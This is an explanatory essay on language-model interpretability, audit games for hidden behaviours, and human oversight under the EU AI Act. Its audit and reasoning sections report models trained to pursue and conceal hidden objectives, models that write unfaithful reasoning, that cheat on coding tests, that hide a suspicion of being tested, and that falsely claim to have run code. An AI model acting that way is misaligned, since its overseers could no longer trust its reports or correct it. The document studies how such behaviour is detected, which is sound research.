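In language models, attention layers move information between words, and other layers process the information at each word. Features show what is present at one point in this process, but not how it leads to an output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described a method for tracing that, which produces a diagram called an attribution graph:

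1. Train a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the outputs of the processing layers from their inputs. The largest one for Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each word on average.
2. Run the model on one prompt and record the active features. Wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the model's real activations, add the difference as an "error node", which nobody can interpret.
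3. Calculate how much each feature contributed to each later one. A contribution is the earlier feature's activation *a* multiplied by the weight *w* that connects the two, and the later feature's total input is the sum *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + …
4. Remove the features that matter least to the output, then group and label the rest by hand. This usually leaves about a tenth of them and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.
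5. Suppress or replace a group of features in the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is necessary because the graph describes the transcoder's version of the computation, and the model may do something different.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku. Given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model output "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model output "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model combined two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

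### Describing activations in words

Labelling features and reading graphs takes a lot of work, so researchers have also trained language models to describe activations directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models, which they called oracles, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one demonstration, the model being examined had learned to play a game in which it led the user towards a secret word, "tree", without using it. The oracle's answers gave both the aim of the game and the word.

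Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they already know, such as questions answered in the text that produced the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that this makes the oracle's answers hard to interpret. Suppose someone gives an oracle a model's activations as it reads a patient's notes, and asks whether the model suspects pneumonia. The oracle may reconstruct the notes from the activations and make its own diagnosis, which would not show whether the model itself suspected it.

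A natural-language autoencoder can be trained without known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) started with two copies of the model they wanted to study. One learns to turn an activation *h* into a written description *z*, and the other to turn *z* back into an activation *ĥ*. Training minimises the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², so a description earns more reward if the second copy can rebuild the activation from it more accurately.

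The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the second copy does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it reconstructs the activation perfectly. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. Most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words, rather than in a private code that the two networks could have developed while training together, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

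The loss does not directly reward true descriptions, and many descriptions contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Statements about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and statements that recurred at several nearby words were more likely to be true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions reflect something that affects the output. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". A description of its activations from before it wrote the second line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and shifted the model's own activations by the difference. About half the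 time, the model then rhymed with the mouse version, though some of the lines were odd.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

A rule-based program might add 36 and 59 using the method children learn at school. It adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1. Then it adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, so the answer is 95. Haiku gets the same answer, but its attribution graph contains two main paths that run in parallel.

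One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates another for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates one for sums ending in 5. Haiku has in effect memorised this entry of the addition table. Together, the two paths favour 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

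Ameisen and colleagues checked this by reversing the activation of some features, so that the features counted against what they normally support. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly unaffected, and Haiku answered 98. This is good evidence that the paths are largely separate. The new last digit is what 9 + 9 would give, as if the 9 had replaced the 6. But when they reversed the features for the 9, Haiku answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the researchers did not fully understand what happens when one digit is missing.

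Haiku also uses the feature for 6 + 9 in text that doesn't ask for addition. For example, the feature was active when the model was about to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year is 36 plus the year before the journal began, which ends in 9, so it ends in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

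They also asked Haiku in a chat to give the sum in one word, and then to explain how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for the chat contained the same features as before, so the reply was right that Haiku had combined 6 and 9, but wrong about the tens digit, which came from the estimate instead of a carried 1.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training taught it to add by adjusting its weights until the answers were right. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations in its training data, which usually describe carrying.

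An expert system can print the rules it applied, but a language model produces an account of its reasoning the same way it produces any other text. The account may be correct, but someone has to check it against other evidence. One sum by a small model from 2024 is too little evidence to estimate how often such accounts are wrong.

### Does written reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

Haiku explained its sum only after giving the answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, and each word becomes input for the next, so the text is more likely to reflect the computation. For example, a model that has to multiply two long numbers may need to write down the partial results to use later.

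A model's written reasoning can still leave out what decided its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

A model can also make up written steps to fit an answer. Lindsey and colleagues describe a case in which a user gave Haiku a calculation that was too hard for it and suggested a result. The written solution looked like an ordinary calculation, but the graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the suggested result to find an intermediate value that would lead to it.

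The problem also occurs in conversations that are less artificial than those with planted hints or impossible sums. Karvonen and colleagues applied the prompt-editing software described earlier to models that write out their reasoning. They found cases where the reasoning did not reflect what had caused the behaviour, and many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even for someone who could read the reasoning.

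Models may also suspect that they are being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6 and used their autoencoder to describe activations at 50 random points in each transcript. In ten of the evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had at least one description suggesting that the model thought it was being tested. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote down this suspicion in any transcript. For comparison, the method flagged two of 50 transcripts from real coding work, and both were conversations about designing tests.

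These percentages are not reliable estimates, because descriptions can be false and nobody can check directly what the model believed. In one evaluation, the autoencoder missed suspicions that the model had written down. But when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, the autoencoder found suspicion equally often or less often, as one would expect if it were detecting something real.

Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve, because they can do more without writing anything down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written steps. It also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

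### A second look at single neurons

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders became popular because single neurons seemed to mix too many concepts to be interpretable. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small language model on how well a person could explain them, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. That year, OpenAI researchers using an automated method found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by their most generous measure.

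In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. He was partly criticising his own work, since he had started the OpenAI project and helped find the circuit first used to argue for superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately, as two "neuron poles". He estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the other 2 to 4%.

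Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts developed in steps that make sense. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its triggers had nothing in common.

His 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and he says it depends on what counts as one job and whether weak activations are included. The increase from 1.7% also reflects newer models, better tools and a different standard, so it does not mean that researchers now understand 90% of how Qwen works.

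*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the apostle. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports Cammarata's view, though a neuron that never adds two concepts at once could still add different ones on different occasions.

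They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so people can still interpret them, but they have to look at many together. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that selected neurons detect harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

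Researchers may need to follow only a small share of a model's neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a Goodfire study that Cammarata co-wrote, examined a model that sends each word to a few of its many "expert" sub-networks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neurons in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, which another model used to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix concepts.

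Researchers posting as inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the model also has a shared part that always runs, which the Goodfire test left untouched. If that part is counted, the test kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. The researchers then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per word rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron had a clear job, nobody could follow them all by hand, much as people could read each of XCON's rules but not predict their combined effect. The group had not yet tested the 90% claim.

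Researchers also disagree about whether neurons are a better starting point than learned features. Ameisen and colleagues found in 2025 that transcoder features did substantially better than neurons on their measures of interpretability and completeness. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that tracing an output through neurons takes no more units than tracing it through features from sparse autoencoders. Nearly all the new evidence on neurons comes from open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters points out that outsiders cannot tell whether this evidence applies to companies' non-public designs, but expects at least some of it will.

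### How much of the computation these methods explain

The available figures measure different things, so nobody can combine them into one percentage:

| Method | Model | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | Small 18-layer model | How often the most likely next word stayed the same with the transcoder in place | 50% |
| Transcoder | Small 18-layer model | Error in reproducing the processing layers' outputs | 11.5% |
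| Transcoder | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Error in reproducing the processing layers' outputs | 21.7% |
| Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts on which a graph gave satisfying insight | About a quarter |
| Natural-language autoencoders | Three Claude models | Variance in one layer's activations that the descriptions captured | 60–80% |
| Strongest 7.8% of expert neurons | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Rise in prediction error with the other expert neurons off | 2.9% |

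The 50% comes from prompts on which the small model was right but not very confident, so the transcoder might match it more often on easy text. Still, an error of 11.5% in the layers' outputs changed the next word on half of those prompts, partly because errors in early layers affect all the later ones.

The figure of a quarter is Lindsey and colleagues' own rough judgement. They stress that even a successful graph captures only a small fraction of what the model is doing. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given. For example, they can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why attention carried it there.

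Some small networks are an exception and can be explained in full. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) presents a full explanation of a small transformer that adds whole numbers. The researchers then placed this transformer inside a larger untrained model and taught the larger model to subtract as well. The larger model reused much of the addition machinery, which made it easier to verify.

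Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full explanation of how its models work. Lindsey writes that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year, towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that does not appear in a model's written reasoning.

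## Does reading a network's insides help to predict or catch its behaviour?

Even a partial explanation of a network would be useful if it helped people catch bad behaviour that ordinary tests miss. This is hard to test because nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults to check an investigation's findings against. Researchers therefore run audit games, in which they train an unwanted behaviour into a model and ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it.

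### Four teams and one hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that score outputs during training. The model learned about these flaws from invented documents. For example, some described reward models that gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal this objective.

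Four teams then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed. Amodei notes that some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools.

But those teams could also search the training data, which included the documents about reward models, so the game doesn't show how much they gained from looking inside the model. Four teams is also a small sample, and nobody can repeat the game with people who already know the answer.

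### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of repetition by using an AI agent as the investigator, since it starts each attempt with no memory of the others. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. For example, one version subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic.

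The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others trained on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to admit it. In the milder form of this training, the models imitated answers that left out the admission. The stricter form also penalised the original admissions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two forms of training against admissions produced 56 models.

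The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of them described it. The researchers made 16 runs for each model and each choice of tool.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Three of the extra tools let it prompt the model in unusual ways, by making the model continue plain text, write the user's next message, or start an answer with words the investigator had chosen. These tools made no difference when the investigator had to write the prompts itself. When a second language model generated a varied set of prompts and returned all the results, success rose to 58.0% with plain text, 53.2% with user messages and 51.6% with chosen openings.

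Five other tools read or altered the model's activations. Two of them were sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which the previous section described. Two more used steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations to push the model towards, say, honesty. The last was the logit lens, which treats the activations in a middle layer as if they came from the final one and lists the words they would produce. Their average effect depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model:

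| How the behaviour was planted | Training against admissions | Success with chat alone, compared with the five tools |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Milder | Rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations | Milder | About 34% either way |
| Invented documents | Stricter | Fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Example conversations | Stricter | Fell by 3.8 percentage points |

Some effects were much larger than these averages. One behaviour was criticising proposals to regulate AI, but only when a specific law came up. On the document-trained version with milder training, chat alone found this in one of 16 runs. The number rose to eight with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with the activation oracle and 15 with each of two prompting tools. None of the five tools helped to find the favouritism towards Anthropic's staff, but having the model write user messages revealed it almost every time,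 because the invented users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic.

No method worked well on models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter training. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The percentages are useful for comparing tools, but they don't estimate how often a real audit would succeed. The investigator knew there was something to find and had ten guesses, whereas someone auditing a real model doesn't know whether it has a hidden behaviour. AuditBench also did not measure how often the tools would lead to false alarms about harmless models.

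### Evidence that the investigator did not use

Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately but did not help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found several reasons for it.

The investigator sometimes made little use of the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could make the model continue plain text, it never did. When it could choose the opening of the model's answer, it often picked words the model would probably have produced anyway.

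Other tools distracted the investigator. Steering models towards honesty made them confess to faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its time following up these confessions. It succeeded 22.3% of the time with that tool, well below its rate with chat alone. Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program, had a similar effect. When the investigator received them, it asked the model about a third as many questions as usual, and often used those questions to check ideas from the summaries.

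The investigator also misread relevant evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked whether the model was cheating.

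Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and a stronger investigator would probably waste fewer of these clues. The result still matters for anyone who plans to rely on such tools, because a clue is useful only if someone thinks of the right explanation for it.

### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools on behaviours that nobody had planted, such as Gemma's mistake about the function with the parameters "max" and "min". They used experiments with edited prompts to write claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less.

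Claude Opus 4.8 then read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In separate runs, it could also question an activation oracle, read descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder, or see which features of a sparse autoencoder were active. The researchers repeated the test with two other models in place of Opus. The table shows how often each gave the higher probability to the true claim when comparing a true one with a false one, so guessing would score 50%:

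| Model making the prediction | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 81.0% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.9% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 78.4% | 65.4% | 74.6% |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and two of them made Gemini's much worse. The result was the same on a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and when Opus could use the tools more often. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

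The tools did influence the predictions. In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. In another case, the descriptions correctly suggested that Gemma was repeating a memorised explanation of some code, regardless of the surrounding text.

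The main problem was that the tools could show that a concept was present but rarely what it caused. The researchers checked the natural-language descriptions for 479 of the true claims and found three cases where they stated that the edited part of the prompt caused the behaviour. With these descriptions, Opus predicted more often that an edit would have no effect, which lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%.

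The researchers acknowledge that nobody needs a tool for this particular task, since anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see what happened. They chose the task because its answers are known. People most want to read a model's insides when there is no such check, for example to find out whether it has classified a prompt as a likely test when its output doesn't mention one. Since the tools failed where people could check them, it would be unwise to assume they work in these cases, though a tool might detect such a classification well even if it can't predict the effect of renaming a parameter.

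Interpretability tools may also help by suggesting explanations that someone can then test in another way. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda reports that his team at Google DeepMind found sparse autoencoders quite good at this, but worse than simple methods such as probes when the team already knew which concept to look for.

Karvonen and colleagues are more doubtful. They took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had led researchers to an explanation. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated prompts in its training data into English but not the replies. Karvonen and colleagues described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In each case, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. A tool could still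 help to choose between such guesses, but it would need the kind of reliability that was missing in the prediction test.

### Are planted behaviours a fair test?

Tools may do better in audit games partly because planted behaviours leave unusually clear traces. If researchers train a model to hide the word "tree", the concept of a tree may be active even in conversations unrelated to trees, so an investigator can look for concepts that don't belong. Gemma's mistake about "max" and "min" left no such clue, because its cause was in the prompt.

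In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) investigated how much the training method matters. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour.) They trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

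Some models were nevertheless much easier to read than others. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on average. When the researchers worked the quirk into the data for a normal stage of post-training, which is closer to how an accidental quirk would arise, the figure was only 10.8%. When they trained new models on the answers of models that already had a quirk, it was 16.3%. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance is unlikely to explain these results.

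This suggests that many audit games make the tools look better than they are. However, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found evidence that the games can also make the tools look worse than they are. Planting a behaviour can damage a model's other abilities. In one published set of models trained to follow a secret rule for deciding whether to buy a car, some could no longer explain a decision because they had trained only on answers of "yes" or "no". When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method, the logit lens became better at revealing the rule. The improvement tended to be largest in the models that had recovered most of their general ability.

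They found a similar pattern in 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues, where the logit lens revealed more about the quirks of models that did better on a test of general knowledge. These are correlations, and both studies used models far smaller than commercial ones. But together the results mean that researchers can't correct for artificial training just by lowering every tool's score. A tool needs to succeed on models trained in several different ways, and preferably on behaviours that nobody planted.

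One new method has passed a small test of the second kind, though it works by changing a model's weights instead of reading its activations. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* that a model should learn a behaviour more easily if it already has a hidden tendency towards it. They tested this on Qwen3.6-35B, which occasionally claims to have run code when it has no way to. Other researchers had discovered this behaviour through a large search for revealing prompts, which found none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs.

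Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of all three behaviours, one at a time. They added a small set of extra weights to the model and let only 5% of them change. The model then made the false claims about code 64% as strongly as when all the extra weights could change, but it did not pick up the other two behaviours. The method needs no knowledge of the prompts that trigger the behaviour, but an auditor has to suspect the behaviour in advance and write examples of it. The researchers did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

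### Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5

Laboratories have already used evidence from inside networks to assess models they released. Nanda describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. The model showed almost no misbehaviour in the company's tests, but it was also much better than earlier models at recognising when it was being tested.

Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction that roughly represented "this is a test", then removed that direction while the model ran. According to Nanda, the model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, so the researchers could rerun them and get more meaningful results. He stresses that the method needed only a simple subtraction and drew on none of the years of work towards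 a complete explanation of networks.

This is an advantage over prompting, because researchers cannot remove a model's suspicion by asking. But altering activations can cause behaviour that the model would not otherwise show, as the false confessions in AuditBench did. If a model misbehaves after such a change, researchers have to find out whether the change caused the misbehaviour. If the model still behaves well, that is more reassuring, provided the change did remove the suspicion.

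Karvonen and colleagues point to further examples in Anthropic's system cards, or published model reports, for Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for suspicions of being tested that the models did not write down, reasoning about how a grader would score an answer, and unexpressed negative emotions. It presented most of the findings with caveats about the tools' reliability, because it had no independent way to confirm the findings.

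### How reliable could it become?

Amodei hopes for much more than this. He wants a check-up, like an MRI scan, that would very probably detect a model's tendency to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses that users could exploit. He argues that behaviour alone can't show whether a model is deceptive, just as asking people whether they are terrorists doesn't reliably identify the ones who are. In 2025, he said he would bet strongly that interpretability will reach this point within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the goal that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

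The published tests from 2026 don't suggest that the goal for 2027 is close. In AuditBench, the best tools did not look inside the model, and in the test by Karvonen and colleagues, reading activations added nothing. Both tests used publicly available tools, and laboratories may have better ones. The longer-term bet could still turn out to be right.

Nanda once shared this kind of hope but no longer expects interpretability to provide highly reliable checks on very advanced AI. One reason is that finding a bad behaviour is much easier than showing that there is none. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous hidden behaviour, and an audit finds 58% of them without any false alarms. Of the 942 models that pass, 42 (about 4.5%) are still dangerous. If the audit finds only 22%, the average success rate on the hardest models in AuditBench, 8% of the models that pass are dangerous, which is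 only slightly below the 10% before the audit.

He still thinks the tools are useful as one layer of protection among several. If a prompting test misses 40% of dangerous models and an internal check misses 70%, the two together miss only 28%, as long as their failures are independent. There is some reason to doubt that they would be, because in AuditBench the models that were hardest to catch with prompting tools were also hard to catch with internal ones. Even so, an internal check such as a probe adds very little computation, so a company could run one on every conversation and send the suspicious ones for closer inspection.

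Accordingly, Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which used to aim at reverse-engineering networks, now chooses practical safety problems and measures its progress on related tasks that it can test today. Nanda argues that without such tests, researchers fool themselves too easily. His team spent the first half of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders' scores on technical measures, and he thinks it learned little until it asked what people could do with the autoencoders.

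Other researchers think this gives up too much. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the aim of fully understanding how networks work, partly because this would make it easier to find out what is really going on in a model. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that people can rarely predict how a major discovery will be useful. It asks the reader to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain in advance how their theories would change the world. A score on a practical task can also rise without anyone learning why, for example when a tool happens to suit the way researchers planted a behaviour.

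Practical tests seem the better guide to which tools an auditor should use now, since a tool that finds nothing in a model with a known fault deserves little trust on a model whose faults are unknown. But the critics are right that these tests can't provide everything people want from interpretability. An auditor who has read the three benefit rules can say that they contain no preference for applicants from a particular town, because there is nowhere else in the program it could be. To say the same of a network, the auditor would need an explanation that accounts for nearly all of its behaviour, and a high score in audit games would not provide that explanation.

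## Why must people still judge the outputs, and how well do they do it?

Proofs, tests and interpretability do not guarantee most of a trained network's outputs, so organisations usually have a person review or approve them. For example, a radiologist reviews the marked scan, or a caseworker signs the refusal. People have three reasons for wanting this, and two of them apply equally to a program made of written rules.

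### What the person is for

A person has to judge whether an output is right when no formula or reference answer can check it, as with a letter explaining a refusal. This depends more on the task than on the technology. A clerk can confirm the result of the three-rule benefit check on paper, but the researchers who tested the expert system MYCIN, which was also rule-based, needed eight specialists to judge its prescriptions. Rule-based systems mostly do tasks like the benefit check, so trained systems need human judges far more often.

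A person must also answer for the decision, because no program of either kind can. Appointing an official isn't enough, though. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to prevent it. A caseworker with 90 seconds per file and no authority to overrule the program is in that position.

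Some choices depend on values, and more accurate predictions cannot settle them. Ji (2026) points out in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that a system helps to define what a decision is about before anyone makes it, for example by turning need into a predicted cost and opportunity into an eligibility threshold. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented the effect of using predicted cost to measure need in a program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Obermeyer's team calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

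A $3,000 limit on savings is a value judgement too. A parliament can debate that limit, whereas few patients knew that developers had used cost as a measure of need. But people can also write down and argue about a developer's choice of what to predict.

### What counts as AI under European law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems, so it has to define "AI system". The official definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers "from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. An explanatory passage, on the Commission's *Recital 12* page, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations" but includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", so the law does not simply separate trained systems from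 rule-based ones.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give examples on each side. Early expert systems for medical diagnosis count as AI, while database filters and ordinary spreadsheets do not. Some familiar systems would probably fall as follows:

| System | Covered by the definition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Three-rule benefit check | Probably not | It applies fixed rules that people wrote |
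| Horizon and the Robodebt calculation | Probably not | They also follow fixed instructions |
| MYCIN | Probably | It draws conclusions from specialists' encoded knowledge |
| One-neuron benefit network | Unclear | The guidelines exclude some uses of logistic regression and some very simple predictors |
| Network with many layers, trained on past decisions | Yes | It learned from data how to produce its outputs |

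The distinction between AI and other software is sometimes unclear. A programmer could move the three benefit rules into an expert system, where an inference engine would apply them. Every household would get the same decision as before, but the program might now count as AI, because the guidelines exclude a system with fixed rules only if it doesn't use logic-based inference. The guidelines are also not entirely consistent, since a later passage mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

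### What Article 14 requires, and from when

The oversight requirement applies only to high-risk AI systems, so most systems that meet the definition are exempt. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores people for loans or assists in surgery. Programs that decide who receives essential public benefits are also high-risk.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. The article also requires suppliers to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law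 can waive this check for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment of 8 July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. Ombudsman Malta's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July.

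Legislators attributed the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then. Systems already in use before the new dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

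### Is the line well drawn?

The Commission's main argument for a separate law is that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so they cannot easily tell whether it treated someone unfairly. The amendment adds bias, unpredictable behaviour and weak robustness to the list of risks. These are good reasons to require more testing and better records for trained systems.

They are weaker reasons for requiring human oversight only for AI. The people Horizon and Robodebt harmed needed an official who understood what the program could get wrong and was willing to disregard its figures, which is close to what Article 14 describes. A similar system in Europe today would probably fall outside the definition of AI. Its victims would have some protection under the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, whatever the technology. But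 that rule has exceptions, and it would have done little about Horizon, because people made the decisions to prosecute.

It would therefore be better to require human oversight according to how a decision can affect someone, rather than how the program was made. This would extend the requirement to much ordinary government software, adding to a compliance burden that the EU has just amended the Act partly to reduce. Limiting the requirement to uses already on the high-risk list would keep the added burden down. The change would be justified only if human reviewers provide enough protection to outweigh that burden.

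### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. It can make them follow bad advice or overlook problems that the machine did not report.

Kathleen Mosier and colleagues studied airline pilots in a flight simulator in 1998. A computer display showed a false engine fire warning while the other instruments showed a normal engine. All the pilots who received the warning shut the engine down, although they said in a questionnaire that such a message would not be enough by itself. About two thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

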